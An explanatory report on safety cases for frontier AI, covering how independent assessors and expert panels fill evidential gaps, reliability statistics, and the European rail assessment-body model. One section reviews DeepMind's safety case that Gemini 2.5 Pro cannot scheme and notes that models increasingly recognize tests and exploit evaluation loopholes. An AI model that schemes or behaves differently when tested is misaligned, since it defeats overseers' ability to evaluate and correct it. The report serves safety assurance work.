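# Independent Safety Assessors and Structured Expert Judgment in AI Safety Assurance

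## Safety cases and the two kinds of expert they call on

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The developer (the organization that builds the system) normally writes it, and a reviewer checks it. Someone with the authority to decide, such as a board of directors or a regulator, then uses it to determine whether the system goes into service. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry had the first formal safety case in 1965. The practice has since spread to hospitals and high-rise buildings. Since 2024 it has attracted serious interest for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety policies.

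Unlike a checklist, which records what the developer did, a safety case has to argue that the system is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds that the reader should presume the system unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise. It divides a case into four parts. The scope fixes the conditions under which the argument holds, namely which model it covers, who can use it and with which safeguards. The objective defines "safe enough", for example as less than one chance in ten million per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more. The other two parts are the arguments and the evidence. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence on whether writing safety cases makes systems safer, though most practitioners believe in the method.

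### One claim, followed down to its evidence

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, work through part of a case about cyberattacks. They invented the details for illustration and do not pretend that the argument is a strong one. Simplified, one branch of it looks like this:

- Top claim: deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk.
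  - Subclaim: the system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack.
    - Subclaim: the developer can detect a new kind of attack and take the system offline within seven days.
      - Leaf claim: the emergency shutdown procedure works.
        - Evidence: a successful test of the procedure.
        - Defeater: staff will not follow the procedure under pressure.

A leaf claim is a claim at the bottom of the argument, supported directly by evidence or judgment rather than by other claims. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or a step in the argument. The defeater above challenges the assumption, which Barrett, Fox and colleagues make explicit, that the test resembled a real emergency. Another might be that the test log is unreliable, which would undermine the evidence. A third might be that the team practiced on a smaller system, in which case the conclusion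 wouldn't follow even though the log is accurate.

Higher up the tree, the steps are close to pure logic. The seven-day subclaim rests on three claims, about monitoring for incidents, revising the safety case and shutting the system down, plus a side-claim that no time passes between these activities. If all four are true, the seven-day subclaim follows. The example is deliberately built this way, using Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want argument steps to be deductive even where that means collecting more evidence. This moves the uncertainty into the leaves and the side-claims. A successful drill doesn't prove that the next shutdown will work, so a person has to judge whether the drill is good enough.

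### Where the evidence runs out

The plainest way to show that a system seldom fails is to run it for a long time and count the failures. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out how little this buys. After *n* hours without a failure, and with nothing else known about the system, the chance of getting through another *n* hours is only about even. A simple calculation gives the same answer. Treat each hour as a trial, and before the test treat every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The probability of *n* successes in a row is then 1/(*n* + 1), and the probability of 2*n* in a row is 1/(2*n* + 1). Dividing the second by the first:

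P(*n* more successes, given *n* so far) = (*n* + 1) / (2*n* + 1)

For a thousand hours, that is slightly more than one half, and more hours do not improve it. Testing to a target of one failure in a billion hours, the kind of figure aviation sets for catastrophic failures, would take around a billion hours, or more than 114,000 years.

Conventional engineers overcome this problem because they have evidence beyond the failure count. They write a specification, trace each requirement into the design, and look for faults at each stage. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written by the safety consultancy Adelard for Britain's nuclear regulator, explains why a trained model provides much less of this evidence. Training data takes the place of a full specification, and nobody can trace an intended behavior to the part of the model that produces it. Outputs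 can also change abruptly between similar inputs, so passing one test is weak evidence that the model will handle a similar, untested input. Adelard concludes that testing alone is very unlikely to give the confidence that nuclear use requires. The paper covers AI components in nuclear operations, but its reasoning probably applies with more force to a public chatbot, which has to handle a much wider range of inputs.

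If Feakins and colleagues are right, developers have made the problem worse. In older industries, a safety case starts with the design and continues until the system is retired. In most of the frontier AI work they surveyed, the safety case is made at release and rests largely on testers having found nothing dangerous. Certifying an aircraft engine requires years of recorded engineering decisions as well as tests.

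The standards ISO 26262, for cars, and DO-178C, for aircraft software, require more rigorous safety work where the risk is greater. In 2025, Barrett, Fox and colleagues knew of no equivalent for frontier AI, which left each developer to decide how much assurance was enough. The gap was still visible a year later. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines a published case whose top claim was that a model could not cause "severe harm". The reviewers found no definition of the phrase in the case and had to adopt their own: more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

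That case concerned the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google DeepMind model, is unable to scheme, meaning to pursue aims its developers did not intend while hiding the fact. The company tested the model on tasks meant to stand in for real scheming. The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that the model does poorly on those tasks, but only weak support for the claim the decision depends on, that the model lacks the relevant abilities in deployment. Test results are even weaker evidence about deployment when a model recognizes that it is being tested. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as increasingly common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities can go undetected before release.

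Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model or the software around it and users change their habits. Retraining is a particular problem. Adelard notes that a correction to a model can alter its behavior on every input, including the ones it handled properly before, so old test results cannot be assumed to still hold. A developer can write an expiry condition into the safety case. Buhl and colleagues sketch one that allows for a year of expected improvement in how people prompt and equip the model, after which the developer must prepare a new case. Setting that allowance requires someone to forecast how much improvement a year will bring.

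Waiting for better evidence also carries risks. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait may leave society exposed. Boards and regulators reviewing a safety case are in much the same position. They will make a decision regardless, and where a leaf claim lacks support, that decision will rest on somebody's opinion, whether or not anyone writes the opinion down. Whether a decision may rest on expert opinion depends first on what the experts are there to do, and safety cases call on them for two quite different jobs.

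### Judging an argument and supplying part of it

In the shutdown drill example, an outsider might read the case, notice that the drill took place on a quiet afternoon after everyone had received a warning, and object that it shows little about a real emergency. The outsider is judging an argument that someone else made. The developer then wants to know how likely its staff are to hesitate, but it has no past emergencies to count. It asks eight people who have handled urgent shutdowns elsewhere for a probability each, and adds their answers to the case as support for the leaf claim.

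The outsider is acting as an independent safety assessor, a competent person or body separate from the developer's work that gives an opinion on the safety case. Developers need one because, according to Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, confirmation bias and conflicted incentives can weaken the argument when developers write their own cases. The eight are taking part in structured expert judgment (also called expert elicitation), a fixed, recorded procedure for obtaining and combining experts' estimates. Buhl and colleagues list expert judgments among the kinds of evidence a frontier AI safety case may contain, alongside tests and mathematical models.

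Safety assessors and expert panels need different checks. *Independent Safety Assessment of Safety Arguments* (Froome, 2005) recommends monitoring assessors by how much of the safety argument they have covered. The eight experts on the panel should instead be checked on whether their numbers tend to be right.

The DeepMind case drew on experts both as a source of evidence and as assessors. It claimed that a misaligned AI would need at least basic situational awareness (roughly, knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances it is in) to cause severe harm, and it labeled the support for this claim "expert consensus". That support consisted of two cited works, with no expert panel or recorded procedure. The outside reviewers who assessed the case read both works and found support for a weaker claim, that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

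Suppose the assessor who spotted the flaw in the drill also offers to repair it, and tells the developer to put the chance of hesitation at five percent. The developer does so, and when the revised case comes back for review a month later, the assessor must judge their own estimate. Nobody independent has checked that number, although the case now appears to have passed an independent review. Froome describes the same problem in British defense projects, where contractors ask the assessor to rewrite passages the assessor has just found unsatisfactory. Froome writes that the assessor should refuse, because rewriting them would mean taking ownership of part of the safety argument. The conflict can also arise when a member of an expert panel later reviews the case that contains the panel's estimates. Few people know frontier models well, so the temptation to use the same person in both roles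 is probably strong.

Assessors can still make estimates. Froome counts separate analyses of reliability among their ordinary tasks. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues did their own analysis of how the model might cause harm so they could check DeepMind's account against it, and they used the results only in their review. An assessor's estimate becomes a problem when the developer's argument depends on it.

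### Audit, assessment and advice

Job titles are a poor guide to which of these things a person is doing. British defense officials named the role "auditor" in 1991 after the drafters had first written "assessor", and by Froome's account people have been confused ever since. The activities are easier to tell apart. A traditional audit checks whether the developer followed its plans, for example whether a drill took place on the date and with the people the safety plan specified. In an assessment, the assessor also judges whether the system is safe enough. That takes expert reading of the documents and often new analysis, because safety is a property of the equipment and a well-run process can still produce something dangerous.

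Advice means helping the developer to do better. Some of it is harmless, and an assessor who calls a passage unacceptable without saying why is not much use. Froome would let assessors comment in general terms on whether a type of argument is acceptable, and point to published standards or similar projects. They could not give specific advice, for the same reason that they could not rewrite passages.

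The AI literature uses "audit" more broadly. Under Brundage and colleagues' definition, an outside auditor with deep access to non-public information rigorously checks whether what a developer says about safety and security is true, and judges how well the developer's systems and working methods meet the standards that apply to them. This includes much of what Froome would call assessment. What such an audit shows depends on the standard the auditor used. If it was the company's own safety policy, a clean result shows that the company followed its policy, but not whether the policy is strict enough.

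An assessor's opinion does not settle the decision either. In the British defense system that Froome describes, the assessor has no veto, and the project team may overrule the assessor's recommendations but remains fully responsible for safety.

### Probability as degree of belief

The elicited expert usually supplies a probability based on judgment rather than counting. Bloomfield and Rushby treat confidence in a claim as a degree of belief and express it as a number between 0 and 1. In betting terms, a person who believes a claim to degree 0.95 should think it fair to stake $19 on it to win $1. Two careful experts can hold different degrees of belief in the same claim without either making an arithmetic mistake, because they know different things or weigh them differently.

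A safety case may contain two kinds of probability that are easily confused. One is part of a claim about the system, such as "The chance of a mass-casualty event is below one in ten million per year." The other is a degree of belief in that claim, such as "I am 90 percent sure of that." Barrett, Fox and colleagues observe that a developer can trade the strength of a claim against confidence in it. The developer can claim that there is no cyber risk and accept low confidence in the argument, or claim only that harm above a certain size has at most a certain probability, and perhaps defend that with more confidence.

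Good calibration is one reason to believe an expert's stated probabilities. Calibration is the agreement between those probabilities and how often the claims turn out true, so of all the claims a well-calibrated expert rates at 0.95, about 95 in 100 should prove correct. Barrett, Fox and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster whose predictions of sun have been wrong one time in twenty. That record justifies 95 percent confidence in the forecaster's next prediction of sun, provided that it is a fair guide to the future.

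An expert can be well calibrated without knowing much. In a city where the sun shines on 70 percent of days, a forecaster who gives a 70 percent chance of sun every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts do not help anyone tell which days will be sunny. A single outcome cannot show whether an expert is calibrated, because an event rated at 5 percent will sometimes happen. Checking calibration requires a set of questions with known answers. An analyst can assemble such a set for everyday probabilities, but directly checking a statement like "one in ten million per year" would require tens of millions of comparable statements with known outcomes, which nobody will collect.

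## Deciding which gaps in the evidence judgment may fill

An evidential gap is a claim that a safety case needs but that tests, data or analysis do not settle. Most of these claims are less extreme than a figure of one in ten million per year. Whether an expert can fill a gap depends largely on what is missing.

### What is missing

The easiest gap for judgment to fill is a quantity that has a definite value but that nobody has measured. *Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation* (Kotra, Lee and colleagues, 1996), guidance from US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff, gives the example of rock under a proposed nuclear waste site. A few boreholes yield some data on how easily water passes through the rock, but the rock varies a lot from place to place, so analysts might ask experts how likely various values are for the whole layer. A geologist can answer sensibly because they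 have studied how water moves through rock and seen measurements from elsewhere. In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, Rae and Alexander (2017) reviewed research on expert estimates from several disciplines and concluded that experts plausibly deserve special weight, but only on well-understood, local causes.

Forecasting what people will do is much harder. Rae and Alexander observe that predicting how a given rate of carbon emissions will change the temperature is a very different task from predicting how governments will respond. According to slides published by the National Academies, the more an outcome depends on individual and social behavior, the more one should ask whether anybody has predictive expertise. A large forecasting competition has identified some people who forecast well, but it mostly covered newsworthy events, so the winners may simply have known more about politics. A developer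 who wants to know how soon criminals will adopt a new model should ask a cybersecurity expert for a forecasting record as well as a résumé.

Assessors also often lack evidence that a test represents real use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to measure the "stress" an environment puts on software. Experts can list the differences between a test and real use and say which ones probably matter. Quantifying their combined effect is harder, unless someone has compared earlier test results with what happened after release.

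A panel of experts is a good way to add hazards to a list but a poor way to certify that the list is complete. An expert can show that a hazard is missing by naming it, but no expert can show that nothing is missing. If ten people fail to think of another hazard, that is weak evidence that there isn't one, particularly if all ten trained in the same field. Rae and Alexander also report that experts tend to build their analysis around the numbers they already have and leave out whatever is difficult to quantify.

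How much risk to accept is a question of values. An engineer may know better than anyone how likely an accident is without knowing how many deaths a society should tolerate in return for the benefits. At the nuclear waste site, experts were to help predict how the site would behave, while the Environmental Protection Agency set the numerical limits it had to meet. The reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case had to define "severe harm" for themselves, which was arguably a choice for a government or a board. People often combine the question of how likely a harm is with the question of whether that risk is acceptable. "Is this model safe enough?" should be split into "How likely is it to cause a billion dollars of damage?", which experts can at least try to answer, and "Is that too likely?", which should be answered by whoever has the authority to accept the risk.

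### The nuclear regulator's conditions

Kotra and colleagues wrote their guidance because the US Department of Energy was studying Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, as a place to bury spent nuclear fuel, and would have to predict the site's behavior over thousands of years. In 1989 the regulator's staff had complained that the department's plans relied too heavily on expert elicitation as a substitute for data and analysis. Under the 1996 guidance, the department should consider formal elicitation, on matters important to showing compliance, when one or more of these conditions hold:

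- Data are not reasonably obtainable, or the analysis is not practical.
- Uncertainties are large and matter to whether the site complies.
- More than one conceptual model fits the available data.
- Someone has to judge whether an assumption meant to err on the side of safety really does so.

Drilling illustrates the first condition, because enough boreholes could ruin the site's ability to contain the waste. The staff would not accept elicitation as a substitute for data the department could reasonably obtain. The department also had to record why it had used judgment instead of data, and to revisit the results if new data might change the experts' minds.

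These conditions are broad, and meeting any one of them is enough. Almost any important claim about a frontier model would qualify under the second. The conditions help a developer decide when to replace casual opinion with a formal procedure, but they do little to show whether anyone knows the answer. Kotra and colleagues warn that following a sound procedure does not guarantee that the regulator will accept the conclusion. They had seen formal procedures disagree. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory elicited estimates of earthquake hazard at 69 reactor sites in the eastern United States, and the power industry's research institute did the same for 56 of them. The two studies used essentially the same data but got significantly different results, mainly because they combined their experts' answers differently.

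### Cooke's principles

Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, a review of 45 expert panels, ask for more. They set out four principles, formulated by the mathematician Roger Cooke, that a method must satisfy before its results deserve to be called scientific:

- Accountability: reviewers can see all the data, including the experts' names and answers, and can reproduce the results.
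- Empirical control: the analyst checks the quality of the experts' numerical answers against observations.
- Neutrality: the way the analyst scores and combines answers encourages experts to state what they really believe.
- Fairness: the analyst does not prejudge the experts before processing their answers.

The "expert consensus" in the DeepMind case, with no panel or recorded procedure behind it, fails on accountability alone.

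Experts are consulted when nobody knows the answer, which makes empirical control seem impossible. Cooke and Goossens respond by asking which problems are suitable for experts. The speed of light does not need a panel, because physicists have measured it. The inclinations of a god are also unsuitable, because nobody is an expert on them in the relevant sense. The toxicity of a chemical to humans is a suitable problem, because scientists could measure it in principle but do not for ethical reasons, and they have measurements from other species.

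A suitable problem always has related measurements. The analyst can turn these into seed questions, which come from the experts' own field and have answers that the analyst knows or will soon know. The experts' performance on them gives some grounds for trusting or distrusting their answers to the target question, whose answer the safety case needs and nobody yet knows. Where no seed questions exist, Cooke and Goossens would settle for a survey of what experts think, or for a panel balanced between interest groups. These may be worth having, but they don't provide evidence that the experts are right.

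### Two claims about cyberattacks

The cyber case that Barrett and colleagues analyze has two main branches. One is the claim that the AI system would not help attackers who use conventional methods in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. "Any realistic setting" makes this partly a claim of completeness, so it needs narrowing before a panel could usefully assess it. Suppose the developer claims instead that a moderately skilled team using the model would still need at least thirty days to take over a hospital's network.

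The narrower claim passes both tests. It meets the nuclear regulator's first condition because the developer cannot time a real attack on a working hospital, and it meets the second if the argument relies on defenders having thirty days to react. The developer should still run timed exercises on a replica network first, and leave the panel to estimate how much a real hospital would differ. For seed questions, the analyst can use completion times from exercises and authorized break-in tests that the panelists have not seen. Accountability is harder because parts of the answers may be too dangerous to publish, but reviewers could read them under restrictions. Neutrality and fairness depend on how the analyst runs the panel. Passing both tests only makes the claim eligible for elicitation, and the developer shouldn't rely on the experts' answer if they do badly on the seed questions.

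The other branch claims that the system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. It easily meets the regulator's first two conditions, because the uncertainty is large and the data are unobtainable. It fails on empirical control, because there are no measurements of attacks that nobody has thought of. An analyst might ask experts how many new types of attack researchers reported in each of the past ten years, but a good score would mostly reflect knowledge of how fast human attackers innovate and would have little bearing on what a new model might invent.

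### Why judgment cannot reach the most demanding targets

Some claims require more confidence than any expert or panel could justify. Littlewood and Strigini made this argument about "ultra-high" dependability, such as aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. That target is reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for thirty years has roughly a one in ten chance of at least one such failure. The objective that Buhl and colleagues sketched for frontier AI is one in ten million per year, or about one in 90 billion per hour.

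Suppose that failures occur at random at a constant but unknown rate of λ per hour, so that the chance of surviving *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*). An observer with almost no prior knowledge starts by treating every rate as equally plausible. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the observer's belief about the rate has the density *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀), which favors low rates. Averaging the chance of survival over that belief gives:

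P(no failure in the next *t* hours) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λ*t*) · *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀) dλ = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, this chance is one half, which agrees with the earlier count of hourly trials. It is much lower for longer periods. After a thousand hours without failure, the chance of another million hours without failure is about one in a thousand.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that such ignorance is unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about what they have built. They therefore calculate what an observer would have to believe before a thousand-hour test to conclude afterwards that the system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer starts at 45.8 percent and reaches 50 percent after the test, so only about four percentage points come from the test and the rest comes from prior belief.

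Passing a test can raise an observer's belief that the system will last until some much later time only by a limited amount. The new belief equals the earlier belief divided by the probability the observer had given to the system passing. A pass therefore doubles the belief of an observer who gave the system an even chance of passing, and barely changes the belief of one who was nearly sure it would pass.

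If an expert is to close the remaining distance, then, the expert has to supply most of the confidence before testing starts. Littlewood and Strigini accept prior beliefs but insist on a scientific foundation for them, and they go through the candidates:

- A development method might have a good record. Starting from ignorance, *n* successes in *n* projects give an expected chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next project succeeds. Ten out of ten still leaves a one in twelve chance of falling short, and "success" here means that the earlier products really were ultra-reliable, which few developers could show.
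- The new product might resemble an old one that worked well, but there is no convincing measure of how similar two programs are.
- A mathematical proof covers a formal description of the system, which may not match the system in the world.
- Several teams might write separate versions to back each other up. This helps less than one would hope, because the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

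Combining these sources helps, but not enough. An expert has nothing else to draw on, so any confidence beyond what the sources support is unfounded.

Strigini (2004), in *Formalism and judgement in assurance cases*, observes that engineers often invoke expert judgment on the hardest issues, but evidence of its accuracy does not always support the respect it receives. Before trusting an expert, Strigini would want to see sufficient relevant experience and a record of accurate judgment in similar circumstances. Nobody can have such a record for failures expected once in a billion hours. Rae and Alexander add that people who estimate such risks never find out whether they were right, so they do not improve with practice. When these people give a probability, they are in effect endorsing the design and the process behind it.

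### Asking for less, and assuming the worst

Littlewood and Strigini's argument is hard to rebut for the targets they had in mind. It leaves room for judgment on smaller claims, and they suggest some themselves. British nuclear guidelines of the time barred anyone from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, which led designers to add separate safety mechanisms. A developer can test a claim of that size. If the developer starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, about 46,000 representative demands without a failure would support the claim with 99 percent confidence.

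In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) objected that readers had taken their earlier work as setting a fixed numerical limit. The limit depends on the system and the evidence, and faster computers had shifted it by making very long simulated tests feasible. Other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment can distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones. Similarly, AI developers can easily run 46,000 prompts, but doing so doesn't show whether the prompts resemble real use or whether the grader is reliable.

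Not everyone has followed the advice to set lower reliability requirements. Littlewood and Strigini noted that a proposed British reactor needed a protection system that failed at most once in a billion demands, a requirement a hundred times stricter than that for a plant from twenty years earlier. Lowering a requirement also means accepting more risk, which they describe as a socio-political decision.

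They also suggest that evidence of careful development may be more useful for judging whether software is free of faults than for estimating its exact failure rate. That might help with a small program that shuts a model down, but it helps little with the model itself, because hardly anyone expects a large neural network to be faultless.

Conservative Bayesian inference is a more technical reply. The analyst asks the expert only for a belief or two that the expert can defend, then calculates with the least favorable prior consistent with them. For example, suppose an expert is 90 percent sure that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 uses, and has no view about the other 10 percent. The system then completes 1,000 independent uses without a failure. How confident can the developer be that it fails no more than once in 1,000 uses? In the worst case, the 90 percent sits exactly at one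 in 10,000 and the 10 percent just above one in 1,000, which gives:

(0.9 × 0.9999^1000) / (0.9 × 0.9999^1000 + 0.1 × 0.999^1000) ≈ 0.96

An assessor who started from ignorance would reach about 63 percent confidence from the same test. The expert's judgment therefore makes a real difference, but only to confidence in a claim ten times weaker than the one the expert believed. For the expert's own claim, the worst case puts the remaining 10 percent of probability just above one in 10,000, where no test can show whether the claim is true or false, so confidence stays at 90 percent however long the testing continues.

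Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive worst-case values for the chance that software will run without failure. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, drop the assumption that tests are independent and give examples from nuclear plants and self-driving cars. They found that an assessor needs a certain amount of confidence before operational testing begins. Without it, testing is futile, and even favorable results will eventually lower the assessor's confidence. Each failure also significantly increases the amount of testing required.

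These methods reduce how much an expert has to supply, and they prevent an analyst from introducing unstated optimistic assumptions. But the expert still has to supply the 90 percent in the example, and if the expert had no good reason for that figure, the 96 percent is no better justified.

### Choosing what to do about a gap

Kotra and colleagues list four options: collect more data, do more analysis, elicit, or change the argument so that the issue no longer needs resolving. They let the developer choose, taking cost and schedule into account. An AI company in a hurry to release a model could probably always find a reason to elicit, so a fixed order is safer. Questions about acceptable risk go straight to whoever has the authority to answer them. For any other gap, the developer can work through these steps:

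1. Gather more data if a feasible test would settle the claim or shrink the gap. The developer who asked eight people how likely its staff were to hesitate during a shutdown should have held some unannounced drills first.
2. Narrow the claim if a weaker one would still support the decision. "No risk of new kinds of attack" might become "we would detect these six kinds within a day". The claims higher in the argument have to weaken to match, and the decision-maker needs to know that they have.
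3. Restrict the use if the narrower claim is not enough for the planned release. With only vetted customers, or a separate safeguard that does not depend on the model behaving well, the argument may need much less from the model.
4. Elicit if what remains is a question that experts have some basis for answering, the analyst can write relevant seed questions, and the answer could change the decision. The required confidence must also be within reach, and it rises when the case depends on many such claims at once.
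5. Otherwise, decline to make the claim. The developer leaves the gap visible in the safety case, and the decision-maker either refuses the release or accepts the risk knowing that nobody has shown it to be small.

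## Appointing an accredited assessor: the European rail model

A developer has an interest in which gaps it fills with judgment, so somebody outside the work should check its choices. European rail law sets out who may do this for a railway, how they qualify and what they must deliver. The central text is *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), which has applied since May 2015. It covers technical changes, such as new signaling, and changes to how a railway operates or is organized. The regulation calls the developer the "proposer", which may be a train operator, the company that runs the tracks or a manufacturer. It calls the assessor an "assessment body".

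### From a significant change to a signed declaration

An assessment body becomes compulsory when a developer plans a significant change. For any change that affects safety, the developer decides "by expert judgement" whether it is significant, using six criteria:

- how bad the credible worst case would be if the system failed
- how new the change is, both to the industry and to the organization making it
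- how complex it is
- how hard it would be to monitor the change in service and step in
- how hard it would be to go back to the old system
- how much it adds to other recent changes that the developer judged not significant

The criterion about recent changes makes it harder to escape assessment by splitting a large change into small ones. If the developer decides that a change is not significant, it only has to record why. *Explanatory Note on the CSM Assessment Body in Regulation (EU) N°402/2013*, written by Jovicic for the EU's rail agency, explains that the assessment body does not review this decision. The national safety authority, which regulates rail, can examine the recorded reasons when it supervises the developer, but no assessor examines a change that the developer has wrongly called insignificant.

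For a significant change, the developer must appoint an assessment body "at the earliest appropriate stage". The developer then defines the system, lists the hazards and shows that each risk is acceptable, in one or more of three ways:

- It can follow a code of practice, meaning a written set of rules that controls the hazard when correctly applied.
- It can compare the system with a reference system, a similar one that has already proved acceptably safe in use.
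- It can estimate the risk explicitly.

The regulation sets numerical targets for explicit estimates. A technical failure that could lead directly to an accident with multiple deaths should happen no more than once in a billion operating hours. The limit is once in ten million hours if the accident would typically affect very few people but kill at least one. Testing alone could not show that a system meets the stricter target, for the reasons Littlewood and Strigini gave. The developer must also control design faults through recognized safety and quality processes.

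The assessment body checks whether the developer applied this process correctly and whether the results are suitable. It may not dictate which of the three ways the developer uses. At the end, it gives the developer a safety assessment report, and the developer signs a declaration that all identified hazards and their risks are controlled to an acceptable level.

A lot depends on that report. When the regulator authorizes a new vehicle or signaling system, it must accept the developer's declaration and can demand further checks only if it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk. Later assessors of the same system may not reopen the report either, if the system will run under the same functional, operational and environmental conditions and the criteria for acceptable risk are equivalent. Mistakes in a careless assessment could therefore carry over into approvals across Europe.

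### The working method

Some assessment bodies understood their job as confirming that the developer had gone through each step, without examining any of them in detail. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Recommendation for Use 01* was a response to this confusion. It describes the work in four steps:

1. Understand the change. The assessor reads the definition of the system, the safety plans, and the description of who does what and how competent they are.
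2. Plan the assessment around the risks that the assessor considers highest.
3. Carry it out. The assessor reviews documents, interviews staff, observes work and audits processes, and tracks each problem until the developer resolves it or it goes into the final report as an open issue.
4. Write the report, with a clear judgment.

The assessor does not have to check everything. The agency asks for a "vertical slice" through at least the highest risks, which means following one risk through every step of the process, rather than a shallow check of the whole case. In the shutdown example, an assessor might start with the hazard that a new kind of attack appears and the system stays online. They would then find the requirement to take it offline within seven days, read the procedure, interview the night shift and examine the log of the drill. The assessor would report a break at any of these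 steps as a finding.

The assessor picks the slices using their own ranking of the risks, not the developer's. An assessor who relied on the developer's ranking would never examine a serious hazard that the developer had wrongly ranked as low. For the same reason, the assessor samples some of the medium and low risks. The assessor need not tell the developer in detail what they plan to examine, because the developer might then put its best work there and neglect the rest.

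The European Union Agency for Railways' *AsBo Recommendation For Use Nr 02*, from March 2023, is a template for the final report. Assessors using it state when the developer hired them, what the contract excluded and which results they took over from other bodies. They sort open issues into "blocking" ones, which prevent a positive report, and "non-blocking" ones, and must justify each non-blocking label. Readers need these details because an assessor who arrived a month before launch and could not see half the system may write the same favorable conclusion as one who was there from the start.

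### Advice and disagreement

The assessment body may not propose solutions, for the same reason that Froome would not let defense assessors rewrite a safety argument. Jovicic would allow advice that an assessor could give to any broadly similar project, such as how to interpret a standard, what good safety management looks like, or what follows from choosing a particular technology. The assessor may not recommend a design, a technology or a specific measure to control a hazard.

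An assessor who explains that one of two designs has a fatal weakness has more or less chosen the other. But the developer still has to work out whether the other design is safe and defend it, which it might not bother to do if the assessor had recommended that design.

The developer can also reject the assessor's conclusions, so the assessor has no veto, as in British defense. In Jovicic's example, a developer believes its safety measures keep a risk acceptable, but the assessor disagrees. The developer may go ahead, but it must monitor in service whether the measures work. It must also justify and document each point of disagreement, and the assessor lists the unresolved ones in the final report. Jovicic thinks such disputes should not arise if the assessor is involved from the beginning, but this seems optimistic when the disagreement is about how much risk to accept.

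### Who may be an assessor

Assessment bodies must meet ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for organizations that carry out inspections. The 2012 edition divides them into three types by independence. A type A body is fully independent of the companies whose work it inspects. A type B body is an in-house unit that works only for its own organization. A type C body may also be part of a company in the industry but can offer its services to others.

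Rail law accepts all three types. Assessors of every type must have had no part in designing, building, supplying, operating or maintaining the system under assessment, or in assessing and managing its risks. An engineer could therefore assess a colleague's project, but not their own. Assessors must also be free of financial and other pressure on their judgment.

Jovicic defends in-house bodies, arguing that some fields of rail engineering have few experts and the available ones may already work for the developer. In such cases, competence may matter more than full independence. Accepting less independence is reasonable if the alternative is an outsider who doesn't understand the equipment. External assessors also face pressure, since the developer chooses and pays them.

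According to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, a new edition of the standard came out on 27 March 2026, and inspection bodies have three years to move to it. INAB, the Irish accreditation body, gives March 2029 as the final deadline. European Accreditation's *Publication of the new international standards* describes the main change as a move from three types to two, "Type A" and "Type non-A", to reduce ambiguity. The "Type non-A" label will not show whether an in-house unit also sells assessments to other companies.

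In each country, a national accreditation body decides whether an organization is competent to assess particular parts of the railway, such as signaling or rolling stock. Under the European Union Agency for Railways' *Recommendation for Use Nr 03*, accreditors should review evidence of staff competence, interview employees they choose, and read a sample of past reports or watch the work. Applicants must be competent in risk assessment and in auditing management systems, as well as in the technology.

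The accreditor keeps checking assessment bodies after accrediting them. If a body no longer meets the criteria, the accreditor must limit, suspend or withdraw its accreditation. A regulator that finds a problem with an assessment can complain to the accreditor, which must take the complaint into account. Accreditors from other countries review the accreditor in turn.

A government can also use "recognition", in which another public body applies the same criteria. This route exists mainly for in-house assessors at train operators and track companies. The rail regulator already has to certify how these companies manage safety, and can judge their in-house assessors at the same time. For purely domestic changes, the developer may use a body that is neither accredited nor recognized if the regulator agrees to relax the administrative requirements. The body must still be competent, independent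 and impartial, and other countries do not have to accept its report.

### The assessor in the signaling standards

European rail projects may also involve an older kind of assessor. EN 50128, a standard for railway software, and EN 50129, a standard for signaling electronics, both call for an "independent safety assessor". They include requirements for the assessor's competence and independence, but nobody has to verify that the assessor meets them. British defense assessors also work without accreditation.

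Jovicic therefore insists that the two roles are not interchangeable. The assessment body's job is broader because it covers every kind of significant change. It need not rely on a signaling assessor's report if it can neither check that person's competence, independence and methods for itself nor ask for more work. One organization may do both jobs if it meets both sets of requirements, which saves the developer from paying for the same assessment twice.

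### Lost speed limits on the Cambrian Coast

Late on 19 October 2017, the signalling computer that controlled the Cambrian lines in Wales restarted itself. Drivers on these lines read their speed limits from a screen in the cab instead of signs beside the track. Seven temporary limits were in force near level crossings, to give people time to see a train coming and get across. The restart erased these limits from the computer's memory and a second system, GEST, failed to reload them, but the signallers' display showed all seven in place.

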